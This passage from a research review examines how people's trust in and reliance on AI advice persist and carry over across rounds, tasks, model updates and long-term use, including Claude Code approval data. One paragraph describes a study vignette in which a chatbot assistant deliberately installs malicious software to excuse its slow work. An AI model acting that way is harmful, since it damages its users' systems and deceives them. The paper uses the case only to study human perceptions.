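A better method is to compare each person's decisions only with other decisions by the same person. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) did this with rock-paper-scissors in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*. In the main part of their experiment, 88 participants played 50 rounds against a human opponent with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's moves. In each round, participants chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation and either kept their first choice or switched. They then saw what their final choice had earned and what the alternative would have earned.

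Always following the algorithm would have raised a participant's chance of winning a round from 31% to 35%. This advantage is hard to notice, and participants rejected about half of the recommendations that contradicted their first choice. The table shows how often they rejected advice in the next round. The last two columns compare the odds of rejecting advice after rejecting it in the previous round with the odds after accepting it. The first of these columns pools all participants. The second, calculated from the researchers' regression, compares each participant only with themselves.

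| Result of the round | Rejected next time after accepting | Rejected next time after rejecting | Odds ratio, everyone pooled | Odds ratio, same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win | 21% | 55% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| draw | 28% | 56% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| loss | 33% | 39% | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Draws provide the cleanest comparison because they neither reward nor punish the decision to accept or reject advice. In the pooled data, participants rejected advice after a draw 56% of the time if they had rejected the previous piece, and 28% of the time if they had accepted it. More than half of that gap came from differences between participants. The within-person ratio implies that someone who rejects 28% of advice after accepting and drawing would reject only about 40% after rejecting and drawing.

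Participants rejected advice in 50% of rounds after rejecting it and in 27% after accepting it. By a rough calculation, nearly half of this gap could arise because some participants reject advice more often than others. The half who rejected the least advice did so in 20% of rounds, and the other half in 51%. If everyone within each half behaved alike and one round did not affect the next, the rates would be 42% after rejecting advice and 32% after accepting it.

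Some link between one choice and the next remains after this correction, and it depends on the result. A participant who rejected advice and won or drew tended to reject it again. The estimates suggest that the same participant was somewhat less likely to reject advice after rejecting it had led to a loss. Participants therefore tended to repeat a choice only if it had not failed, and for those who had rejected advice, a draw had the same effect as a win. Gill and colleagues suggest that participants judged the algorithm more strictly than themselves, or that people who were reluctant to follow it needed strong evidence to change course.

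Participants also made little use of seeing how the other choice would have turned out. After a win, it made no difference whether the other choice would have lost. When they had rejected contradictory advice and lost, they still tended to reject the next piece of advice unless they saw that the rejected advice would have won. They did so even when it would have led to a draw, a better result than their own.

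This is the best evidence that one decision about AI advice influences the next, but it has two limits. First, comparing people with themselves removes only differences that last for all 50 rounds. A participant who believes for ten rounds that she has seen through her opponent may reject advice repeatedly because she remains confident, not because each rejection leads to the next. Second, the pattern changed when the opponent was a copy of the algorithm. Participants rejected 44% of all advice, up from 35%. A loss after accepting advice no longer made them more likely to reject the next piece, and a draw after rejecting advice no longer had the same effect as a win.

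The method also introduces an error in the opposite direction, which matters for short experiments. Suppose a user follows advice at random half of the time over three rounds. If we calculate how often she follows advice right after having followed it in each possible sequence, the average is 42%, not 50%. This happens because each decision is also part of the personal average used for comparison. The error lowers the apparent carry-over by only about two percentage points over 50 rounds, but by about 11 over ten rounds, which could hide a real effect.

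### Experiments that would isolate past reliance

An experiment to show that reliance itself carries over would have to change only how much people rely on the advice at first. Researchers could require randomly chosen participants to follow the advice in the first ten rounds, show all participants whether it was right, and then let everyone decide freely. Since both groups would have seen the same track record, a later difference in reliance would have to come from how much they had followed the advice earlier. However, people who are required to follow advice may not form the same habit, or feel the same need to justify following it, as people who choose to.

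A gentler method is to pay some participants a small bonus for following advice early on. Suppose those offered the bonus follow 80% of early advice and the others follow 50%, and after the bonus ends the rates are 56% and 50%. The difference has fallen from 30 points to six, so a fifth of the extra reliance has carried over. This calculation assumes that the bonus affects later behaviour only through early reliance. That assumption fails if participants take the bonus as a sign that the system is good, or that it needs promoting.

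Researchers can also change the conditions halfway through an experiment. They might randomly assign people to two groups and make one group wait ten seconds whenever its members want to see advice, then remove the delay. If the groups have seen equally good advice but still differ many rounds later, their history must be the cause, because random assignment spreads lasting differences between people evenly over both groups.

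Kahr and colleagues, Srinivasan and Thomason, and Gill and colleagues all let participants choose how much to rely on the AI's advice from the first round onward. Their results are consistent with past reliance causing later reliance, but also with slowly changing trust influencing both.

### Inertia in the control room

Researchers who model trust and reliance mathematically have to separate the same explanations, and those studying industrial operators did so early. Using their simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee and Moray fitted a "trust transfer function", an equation that describes how a change in the plant's behaviour affects the operator's trust over time. They also proposed that operators choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the automation against their confidence in their own ability.

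The dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports three experiments on these ideas. In the first, the effects of faults on trust were spread over several trials. In the second and third, a time-series model described how much operators used the automation. In plain terms, a model of this kind has the form

use now = φ × use last time + a × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + chance

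The model has a separate term for each of three explanations of persistence. In the first, the number φ measures inertia, the tendency to repeat the last trial's behaviour regardless of the operator's current attitudes. The second term contains those attitudes, and the third contains the operator's lasting preference for automatic or manual control.

If φ is 0.6, for example, a momentary scare that lowers use by 20 points on one trial lowers it by 12 on the next, then by about 7 and 4 on the two after that. Inertia also enlarges the effect of lasting changes. A permanent loss of trust that lowers use by 10 points at first will eventually lower it by 10/(1 − 0.6), or 25 points. An operator who has just lost trust will therefore reduce their use only partly at first, and the full effect will show only in later trials.

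Leaving out the personal bias term can make a researcher overestimate inertia. If the equation were fitted without that term to the imaginary group of 80% and 20% followers, φ would be 0.36, although the true value is zero. In the second experiment, the full model explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. This fit does not show how much of the persistence was inertia, because the bias term alone can explain much of the variation if operators mostly keep to their own preferred settings.

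Inertia can also arise inside the decision. Decision field theory, a psychological model of choice, treats a preference as something that builds up gradually. For an operator who chooses between automatic and manual control, a simple version of the update is

new preference = (1 − s) × old preference + s × (trust − self-confidence)

The operator switches to automatic control when their preference for it rises above an upper threshold, and back to manual control when that preference falls below a lower one. Between the thresholds, the operator keeps using the current mode.

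Suppose the thresholds are +10 and −10, s is 0.2, and an operator with a preference of +20 is using automatic control. A serious fault then lowers trust to 20 points below self-confidence, where it stays. Over the next seven trials, the preference falls to 12.0, 5.6, 0.5, −3.6, −6.9, −9.5 and −11.6. The operator therefore keeps using the automation for the first six trials, despite trusting it less than their own skill, and switches to manual control on the seventh.

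The thresholds also mean that two people with the same trust, self-confidence and current preference can behave differently. If both have a preference of zero, each will keep using the type of control they have been using, whether automatic or manual. This is true carry-over of reliance, because only their past behaviour distinguishes them. The thresholds may also explain why small improvements to a system can have no visible effect on people who have stopped using it, even if their trust has started to rise.

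*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a dissertation that draws on the legal-case experiments as well as multi-session and field studies, concludes that some initial experiences anchor people's behaviour and cause temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. These findings fit inertia in that the effects fade, whereas a fixed personal preference would persist.

### Hidden states of trust

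Trust ratings are not available for most everyday use, so some models infer trust from behaviour. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Theirs has three states, which they labelled low, medium and high trust, and three parts:

- The chance of starting in each state depends on the person's background and the first task.
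- The chance of moving to another state depends on the current state, the new task and what happened last time.
- The chance of accepting the advice depends on the current state, the task and what happened last time.

A person's last experience with an AI includes both whether the AI was right and whether the person followed its advice. Following the advice can affect the next decision either by changing how much the person trusts the AI or directly, without changing trust.

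The researchers fitted the model to 245 online workers who judged from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker did 20 tasks with an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned the correct answer each time. Workers gained 10 points for each right answer. For each wrong answer, one group lost 5 points and the other lost 20.

The model predicted the decisions of workers whose data had not been used to fit it, and did so better than any of the alternatives. These included standard machine-learning methods and a model in which people use the AI's recent accuracy to calculate the gains and losses from accepting its advice. Another alternative used an explicit rule in which trust moves partly towards the latest experience, partly towards the average of the person's past trust, and partly towards a level set by the person's background.

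For example, suppose a user's trust is 60. A bad answer pulls it towards 20 with a weight of 0.2, her past average pulls it towards 70 with a weight of 0.1, and her disposition pulls it towards 65 with a weight of 0.1. Her new trust is 60 − 8 + 1 + 0.5, or 53.5. The past average helps return trust to its earlier level after a shock. This rule sometimes did as well as the hidden states at predicting how many people would accept the advice on each task, but it did significantly worse at predicting individuals.

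Li and colleagues then removed parts of their model to see which ones mattered. Predictions became significantly worse when the last experience could no longer affect trust, and also when it could no longer affect the decision directly, so they conclude that experience does both. However, the last experience includes both whether the AI was correct and what the person decided, so this test doesn't show that past reliance has an effect separate from the AI's track record.

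It is also uncertain whether the hidden states represent trust. The researchers didn't ask workers how much they trusted the AI, and named the states according to how often people in them accepted advice. As would be expected if the states reflected trust, people in the high state were an estimated 15 percentage points or so more likely to stay there after accepting right advice than after accepting wrong advice. But people in the low state were also 19 points more likely to stay there after accepting right advice, which is the opposite of what would be expected. Workers also didn't give an answer before seeing the advice, so some of the advice they "accepted" may not have changed their answers.

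A hidden state explains persistence in the same way as the drifting trust in the table of imaginary users. People follow advice repeatedly because they remain in the same state, even if following it once doesn't make them more likely to follow it again. When penalties for errors were higher, workers were two to four percentage points more likely to stay in the same state. Higher stakes made reliance slightly more persistent, although they might be expected to make people more responsive to errors.

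### Saved effort and habit

Past reliance can also make further reliance easier. Suppose a new planning assistant takes half an hour to learn and then saves five minutes on each task. Someone with four tasks left would lose ten minutes overall by starting to use it. A colleague with the same tasks left who has already learned it would save twenty minutes by continuing. So even if the two trust the assistant equally, their different past use gives only one of them a reason to use it now.

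Habit requires no such calculation, since someone who has opened the same assistant at the same point in her work hundreds of times may open it again without deciding to. Such a habit should respond little to the latest result and should weaken when the setting changes, for example after a redesign that moves the button for opening the assistant. People who use the assistant to save effort should keep using it after the redesign if it is still easy to use, and so should people who believe it is accurate. A change of setting is therefore one of the few events outside the laboratory that could help researchers tell these mechanisms apart.

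The rock-paper-scissors players do not seem to have acted out of habit. Among those who had just rejected advice, 56% rejected the next piece after a draw but only 39% did after a loss, so the latest result mattered a good deal. But 50 laboratory rounds, with 12 seconds for each choice, are a poor test of habits that might take months to form. Players may also have rejected contradictory advice partly because it took less effort, since they only had to keep the choice they had already made.

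### People who stop relying stop learning

Reliance can also persist because it determines what people find out. A driver who ignores a route planner learns how long her own route takes but not how long the recommended one would have taken. If she underrates the planner, she gets no evidence to correct her. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either.

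The Beta-Bernoulli formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the learner driver starts out believing that the assistant is right 70% of the time, when it is really right 80% of the time, and the strength of her belief, S, is 10. She thinks she would be right 65% of the time on her own, so she follows the assistant as long as her belief is at least 65%. If she learns the result of every answer, whether or not she follows it, there is a 3% chance that her belief will be below 65% after 20 answers. If she learns the result only when she follows the advice, and gives up as soon as her belief falls below 65%, there is a 34% chance that she will have given up by then.

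The difference comes mostly from bad luck at the start. If the first answer is wrong, which has a 20% chance, her belief falls to 0.64, and she stops following the advice and no longer learns whether it is right. With full feedback, a single right answer would lead her to follow it again. She updates by Bayes' rule in both cases, so a user can permanently under-rely on a good system without misjudging any of the evidence she sees. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because a user who overrates a system keeps following it and seeing its errors.

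Selective feedback is a problem of missing information, so it should disappear when people see the results of advice they didn't take. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one whether or not they had delegated the question. They changed their stated belief in the AI after 30% of the questions they had delegated and 33% of those they had answered themselves, so answering for themselves did not noticeably reduce how often they revised it.

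The rock-paper-scissors players had the same information and often disregarded it, so a hot stove effect can't explain why they kept rejecting advice. Giving people full feedback would therefore not remove every kind of inertia. A hot stove effect was possible in the housing experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues, where people had to ask to see a suggestion.

Following advice can also hide its errors. If an AI assistant tells a learner driver that she isn't ready for her test and she postpones it, she will never know whether she would have passed. A manager who turns down every applicant that an AI system advises against never sees how those applicants would have performed. In cases like these, users find out whether the advice was right only if they ignore it.

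## Does trust earned on one task carry over to another, or to a new version?

A learner driver who has practised theory questions with an AI assistant for a month may then ask it to compare insurance policies. The assistant's name and chat window are the same, but its track record with her comes from a different kind of question. Older automation rarely raised this problem because an autopilot or a pill-recognition model does one job. A general-purpose assistant edits text, plans trips and answers factual questions in a single conversation, and its accuracy can differ widely across these tasks. Its developer can also replace the model behind the name, so last month's record may no longer apply even to theory questions.

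### From one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues designed their experiment partly to study how trust changes when people switch tasks. They used a scripted AI that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of picture questions. Each of the 240 participants switched tasks twice, giving 480 transitions, and stated a starting belief before each new task.

Participants who ended one task with a belief ten points higher started the next about three points higher. The estimated carryover was 0.296 points per point in the main model, which allows for each participant's usual level of belief, and 0.432 in a pooled model, which does not, so part of the pooled figure probably reflects lasting differences between people. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues classed 42 of the 240 participants as not updating their beliefs on any of the three tasks. Someone who enters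 70 throughout, for example, will have matching beliefs across tasks without having learned anything from them.

A stricter analysis in the appendix, which compares participants only with themselves, estimates the carry-over at 0.041, not significantly different from zero. But this method understates carry-over in short series, and each person here made only two transitions, so the result does not establish that almost all of the apparent carry-over is disposition. For example, suppose that people keep 70% of a difference in starting belief until the end of a task, and that chance shifts their beliefs with a standard deviation of 15 points at the start of each task and again during it. A true carry-over of 0.30 would then be estimated at about 0.01.

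The order of the tasks offers a better test because the researchers assigned it at random. If experience carries over, people should start a task with higher beliefs about the AI's accuracy when it did well on the previous task. The paper seems to contain two answers. Its main text describes an analysis that replaced the previous belief with the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task and found no significant effect (0.018). According to the appendix, that analysis included both the previous belief and the AI's accuracy. When accuracy was the only measure of the previous task, its effect was 0.088 and clearly significant.

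| What the model includes from the previous task | Effect of ending belief | Effect of the AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ending belief, main model | 0.296 | – |
| ending belief, pooled model | 0.432 | – |
| ending belief and accuracy | 0.425 | 0.018, not significant |
| accuracy | – | 0.088 |
| ending belief, each person compared with themselves | 0.041, not significant | – |

The two results for accuracy are compatible. The AI's accuracy changes what people believe by the end of a task, and they take part of that belief into the next one. Accuracy therefore affects what they believe at the start of the next task, but Biswas and colleagues are right that it has no detectable influence once a model holds the ending belief constant.

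An effect of 0.088 means that people started about five points higher after a task with 90% accuracy than after one with 30%. This fits the rest of the data. A user who starts at 70%, with a belief strength of 10 and half the Bayesian rate of updating, would end those two tasks 15 points apart. If 30% to 43% of that gap carried over, the user would start the next task four to six points higher after the more accurate one. The within-person estimate of 0.041 would predict a difference of less than one point, which is another reason to think that estimate is too low.

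However, the AI's accuracy was tied to the task, so people who had just seen a 90% accurate AI had also just been looking at pictures. By the third task, everyone had done both of the others and only the order differed, so the five-point average may understate the effect of a single good or bad first task. Even so, the effect is modest. Based on how belief related to delegation in the same experiment, a five-point increase in belief would raise the odds of delegating the first question of the new task by about a tenth.

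Participants seem to have had little idea which tasks suited the AI. With their previous belief held constant, their average starting beliefs for the three tasks were within three points of each other, although the AI's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

### How much carry-over is justified

Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to reset their trust fully at the start of an unrelated task, so they treat any carry-over as irrational. This is correct only if an assistant's accuracy on one task is unrelated to its accuracy on the other.

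Suppose that on any kind of question, half of all assistants are right 80% of the time and the other half 40%. Before using an assistant, the learner should expect it to be right 60% of the time. She then sees it answer ten questions about road signs and get eight right. The probability that it is in the better half on road signs is now 97%, and she should expect it to be right on 79% of road sign questions. If it had got only three of the ten right, she should expect 40%.

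Her expectations on insurance should depend on how often assistants are in the same half for both subjects. The table shows what she should believe at the start.

| Assistants in the same half on both subjects | Correlation | After 8 of 10 right | After 3 of 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 65% | 0.3 | 66% | 54% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 69% | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 79% | 40% |

Full resetting is right only in the first row. If r is the correlation between accuracy on the two subjects, and assistants vary equally on both, the rule is

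starting belief = usual accuracy on the new task + r × (belief about the old task − usual accuracy on the old task)

A carry-over of 0.30 is therefore right only when the correlation is 0.30. Among language models the correlation is probably well above zero, since a newer or larger model usually beats an older one on many tasks. This can be true even when accuracy differs greatly between tasks. An assistant may be right on 30% of grammar questions and 90% of picture questions and still be better than its competitors at both. The learner should carry over how much better or worse the assistant did than she would expect on such a task, rather than the raw percentage.

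In the experiment, an AI that was right 30% of the time on one task was right 60% or 90% of the time on the next, so carrying over a low opinion of it made participants' judgments of it less accurate. But participants could not have known that the researchers had arranged this change. The experiment is good evidence that people carry beliefs over, but it cannot show that they do so too much.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) comes closer to showing an error. Its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and they never fully understood its strengths and weaknesses. People who expect this should carry over far more than the three points in ten that Biswas and colleagues estimated. Random noise in the stated beliefs would lower that estimate, which may explain part of the difference.

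People may also misjudge how well an AI's performance on one task predicts its performance on another. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks that people find easy and its successes on tasks that people find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a related result by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants considered a predictive model less accurate when it made errors on "easy" tasks than when it made them on "difficult" or "impossible" ones.

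Inferring someone's ability at one task from their performance on another works well when judging people. Someone who cannot add two prices will not manage a tax return. But an AI system may fail at something a child can do and still be good at work that takes an adult years to learn. If the learner sees her assistant miscount the cars in a photograph, she may stop asking it about insurance law, although the miscount is weak evidence of how well it answers those questions.

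### When the model behind the name changes

A new version also raises the question of how much trust to carry over, but the user may not realize this. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients.

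Imagine 1,000 patients. The old version is wrong about 50 of them, all younger, and the doctor catches these errors because she checks every younger patient herself. The new version is wrong about 20, all elderly, and she checks none of them. The system makes fewer errors, but the number she misses rises from zero to 20.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of such updates with a game in which an AI called Marvin told online workers whether each of 150 box-like objects was defective. Workers earned four cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. They could not learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn where Marvin failed, for instance on every blue square.

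After 75 objects, an update raised the accuracy of the AI, Marvin, from 80% to 85%. One group of workers got an update that was compatible with what they had learned. It added no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and the group's results improved. Another group got an incompatible update, with errors in new places. They did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version because they had to learn a new rule, though their results later stabilised.

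Under these payments, knowledge of the old version can cost a worker money. A worker who avoids blue squares accepts 80 of every 100 verdicts, all of them right, and earns $3.20. If the updated Marvin is wrong about 15 objects in 100, none of them blue squares, and she keeps to her rule, she accepts 65 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents. A newcomer who accepted everything would earn a dollar. She earns less because her knowledge of where to trust Marvin is out of date, even though Marvin has become more reliable overall. A general trust rating would probably not detect this, because her overall level of trust is not the problem.

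Bansal and colleagues also propose a measure of compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The additional data improved predictions in all six comparisons, but compatibility was only between 40% and 76%. Developers can raise it by adding a penalty during training:

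total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. Developers could at first gain compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but getting close to full compatibility reduced accuracy more. The score's weakness is that it counts all new errors equally. In the example of 1,000 patients it would be 98%, yet the update is harmful because every new error falls where the doctor has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility for an individual user, which requires the new version to be right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusts the system. The doctor's update fails this test. They propose the score for systems with many users, where tracking each person's expectations may be too difficult.

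People often kept their trust in a system after an update had reduced its performance, according to work by Zhang and colleagues cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a paper on AI agents that learn from users' feedback. The paper also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that a change in a system's explanations affected how accurate and consistent it seemed. Users may therefore miss a real decline and react to a change of style. The paper links this to a wider tendency to assume that a new version is an improvement, which may also help explain why the update notice restored trust in Pareek and colleagues' experiment.

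A user who learns that a model has been replaced has good reason to hold her belief less firmly, even if she has no reason to raise or lower it. Suppose the learner started at 70% with a belief strength of 10 and has since seen 90 answers, 81 of them right. Her belief is now 88% and rests on 100 real and imaginary answers. When she hears that the developer has replaced the model, she might give this evidence a fifth of its former weight, which leaves her belief at 88% but resting on the equivalent of 20 answers. If the new version then gets 14 of its first 20 answers right, her belief falls to 79%. If she hadn't heard about the change, it would fall only to 85%, because she would be averaging the new errors with the old model's long record.

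Neither the game with Marvin nor Pareek and colleagues' experiment involved an assistant people had used for months. Everyday chatbot users see no score after each answer and may have far more habits to revise, so they could take much longer to adapt than Bansal and colleagues' workers.

### From one system to others

People also carry opinions over between systems that share neither a name nor a developer. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mainly about algorithms that governments use for decisions such as allocating benefits. Participants told of an algorithm's failure drew stronger conclusions about a different algorithm than participants told of a human official's failure drew about a different official.

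Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems are all much alike. In a separate check, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various human and algorithmic decision-makers, averaging 5.3 out of 7 for humans and 1.9 for algorithms. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. But government agencies often build their systems separately or buy them from different suppliers, so one system's failure is probably weaker evidence about another than people assume. The researchers also found signs that such failures can make people less inclined to apply for public services.

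These studies concern people's conclusions about other systems more than their use of advice. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied aversion to algorithms more directly in *One Bad Apple*, a survey experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues propose that this happens because the failure lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. The finding needs replication because it comes from a short conference paper.

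One assistant's moral failure can also make people think worse of other assistants of its kind. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. The assistant either deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind or followed normal procedure. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely that assistant and assistants of its kind in general were to act immorally. The misconduct raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.9 and that of human assistants from 2.7 to 3.5. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

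In a second experiment, 684 people read about a fictional office assistant named Ezal, then rated the moral character of AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still lowered ratings of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but it did not lower ratings of humans when Ezal was a human. Manoli and colleagues did not test whether anyone would refuse another system's advice.

Some spillover between systems is justified, for the same reason as between tasks. Two chatbots with different names may run on the same model and make the same mistakes. If they do, an error by one is strong evidence about the other. Users often cannot tell, because a chatbot's name may not indicate which model it runs on.

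## What happens over weeks, months and years of use?

Most experiments on AI advice finish within about an hour, and the researchers control how good the advice is and when it changes. Someone who uses an assistant for a year may give it harder work as she learns what it can do, switch to new versions several times, or stop using it. Studies of long-term use are therefore more realistic, but they make it harder to tell how far experience itself changed trust or reliance. People who give up on a system are a particular problem because they usually drop out of the data too.

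### Two weeks of schedules and deliveries

Gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber and DoorDash, choose their hours without knowing what those hours will pay. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers a tool that used past data to estimate earnings for each hour of the week. It recommended the hours in which a driver would earn the most, or the fewest hours that would reach an earnings target. Drivers could ignore the recommendations. They were supposed to use the tool on seven days within two weeks, and each day they rated their trust in it and how much they intended to use it the next day. Only 33 completed all seven days.

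The researchers showed the estimates in four ways. One group saw average earnings for the week, and another saw an average for each day. A third saw a range from pessimistic to optimistic, and a fourth saw the same range with more cautious wording about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average.

Showing drivers the plain range raised their trust at first, but the advantage was gone after a week. Before the first day of driving, drivers who saw the range rated their trust at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for those who saw only the weekly average. After seven days of comparing the estimates with real earnings, the two groups no longer differed significantly, and the group with the range was 0.07 points lower.

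Drivers said they had earned about what the tool estimated on 49% of days, more on 23% and less on 28%. The table shows the trust ratings that the researchers' regression predicts when actual earnings equal the estimate.

| How the driver saw the day's earnings | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least as high as the estimate | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| below the estimate | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

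On the first day, a disappointing result went with lower trust, but by the seventh day it went with higher trust. Drivers may have learned that a slow day is normal and is weak evidence about the tool, but that could only eliminate the first-day pattern, not reverse it. Drop-out could explain the reversal. If drivers who distrusted the tool left after a bad day, those who still reported bad days in the second week would mostly be people who liked it anyway. The regression adjusts for each driver's usual level of trust, which should reduce this bias but can't remove it. With so few drivers left, the reversal could also be chance.

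Chen and colleagues counted drivers as continuing to rely on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey. With trust held constant, the rate was 21 percentage points higher after days when earnings seemed to reach the estimate. An extra point of trust raised the rate by only three percentage points, which was not significant. Reliance therefore did not closely follow trust among working drivers, much as in laboratory studies, although this measure records intentions rather than hours driven.

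The displays also affected trust and reliance differently. Drivers who saw daily averages or the cautiously worded range reported the lowest trust, yet their reliance was about 27 percentage points higher than that of drivers who saw only a weekly average. Chen and colleagues point out that fewer drivers dropped out of the low-trust groups. A dissatisfied driver who leaves counts as no longer relying on the tool but also stops giving it low trust ratings, so a group that loses such drivers will appear to trust the tool more and rely on it less. Drop-out can't explain the whole difference in trust, because the groups already differed after the first day, when few people had left.

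First impressions may have lasted. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said their results in the first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the trial. Drivers whose earnings reached the estimate on the first day finished with trust scores about half a point higher than the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

For her dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, Patricia Kahr ran an experiment in which participants planned deliveries with an AI's help in four sessions over two weeks. She examined the effects of changes in the AI's performance, of how the AI was presented and of how uncertain the task was. Across this and her other studies, she found that people did not always adapt well when a system's performance changed.

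Suppose two planners each judge an AI by averaging over its whole track record. Each receives 20 pieces of advice per session and updates by the Beta-Bernoulli formula, starting with an estimated accuracy of 70% and a belief strength of 10. One planner's AI is right 90% of the time in the first two sessions and 60% in the last two. The other planner's AI has these accuracies in the reverse order. The table shows how accurate each planner believes the AI to be.

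| AI's accuracy | After session 2 | After session 3 | After session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 60% | 86% | 79% | 74% |
| 60%, then 90% | 62% | 70% | 74% |

After the third session, the first planner overrates the AI by 19 percentage points and the second underrates it by 20. Both errors shrink slowly as evidence accumulates.

### Chatbot users over weeks and a year

Longer studies of chatbots mostly measure how people feel about the chatbot rather than whether they follow its advice. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The outcomes included how much they felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were at being separated from it. Someone can depend on a chatbot in this way without thinking its answers are accurate.

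*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) comes closer to advice-taking, because its chatbot coached people to be more physically active. Participants rated their trust in it every week for up to six weeks. Their opinion of the chatbot improved modestly over time, but 18 participants did not complete all six weeks. If the people who liked it least left first, the average would have risen even if nobody changed their mind.

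People can also come to like a chatbot less as they use it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people held seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. Participants found it less attractive as a companion over time and told it less about themselves. The researchers fixed the number and length of the conversations, so people who lost interest could not use the chatbot less, as they might have done at home.

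Drop-out can make the results of a long survey very uncertain. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters. About a year later, only 439 of them completed the second survey, and 108 of those said they no longer used chatbots. So 75% of the people who replied still used chatbots, but the figure for the original group could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone who didn't reply had quit, to 91%, if none of them had.

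The researchers counted the 108 as having zero use, and found similar results when they excluded them. They also applied a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return for the second survey and adjusts the results to match. The correction depends on how well it models why people return. If some people didn't reply because the chatbot had disappointed them, and nothing in the first survey predicted this, the results are still biased.

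Studies of real conversation records don't need people to return for a survey, but they have to separate carry-over from lasting differences. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 98,007 chatbot conversations and found that users' tendency to check or challenge answers seemed to persist from one turn to the next. Most of this persistence disappeared once they accounted for differences between conversations.

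### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes computer programs, edits files and runs commands. Until August 2026, its standard settings required the user to approve each action, but users could choose to let it act without asking, which is a form of reliance.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions also became more common. Users with about ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

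Anthropic suggests that the rise in automatic approval reflects a change in how users supervise, rather than a decline in supervision. A user who approves every step can reject a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. If she approves everything automatically, she has to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, so she may interrupt more often.

This change of method probably can't explain the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose that sessions are equally long and that experience changes only the share of them with automatic approval, from 20% to 40%. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in sessions with automatic approval and 1% in the others:

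0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

Such a large gap seems unlikely. Experienced users probably also interrupt more often under the same settings, perhaps because they recognise trouble sooner or because their work is harder.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The data also don't show how many errors users missed, so a higher interruption rate can't prove that supervision remained equally effective when its form changed, although it may have.

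### Rival explanations for the rise

All of these figures compare users at different stages, and the people who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The analysis covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so reaching 750 sessions would have taken about five a day.

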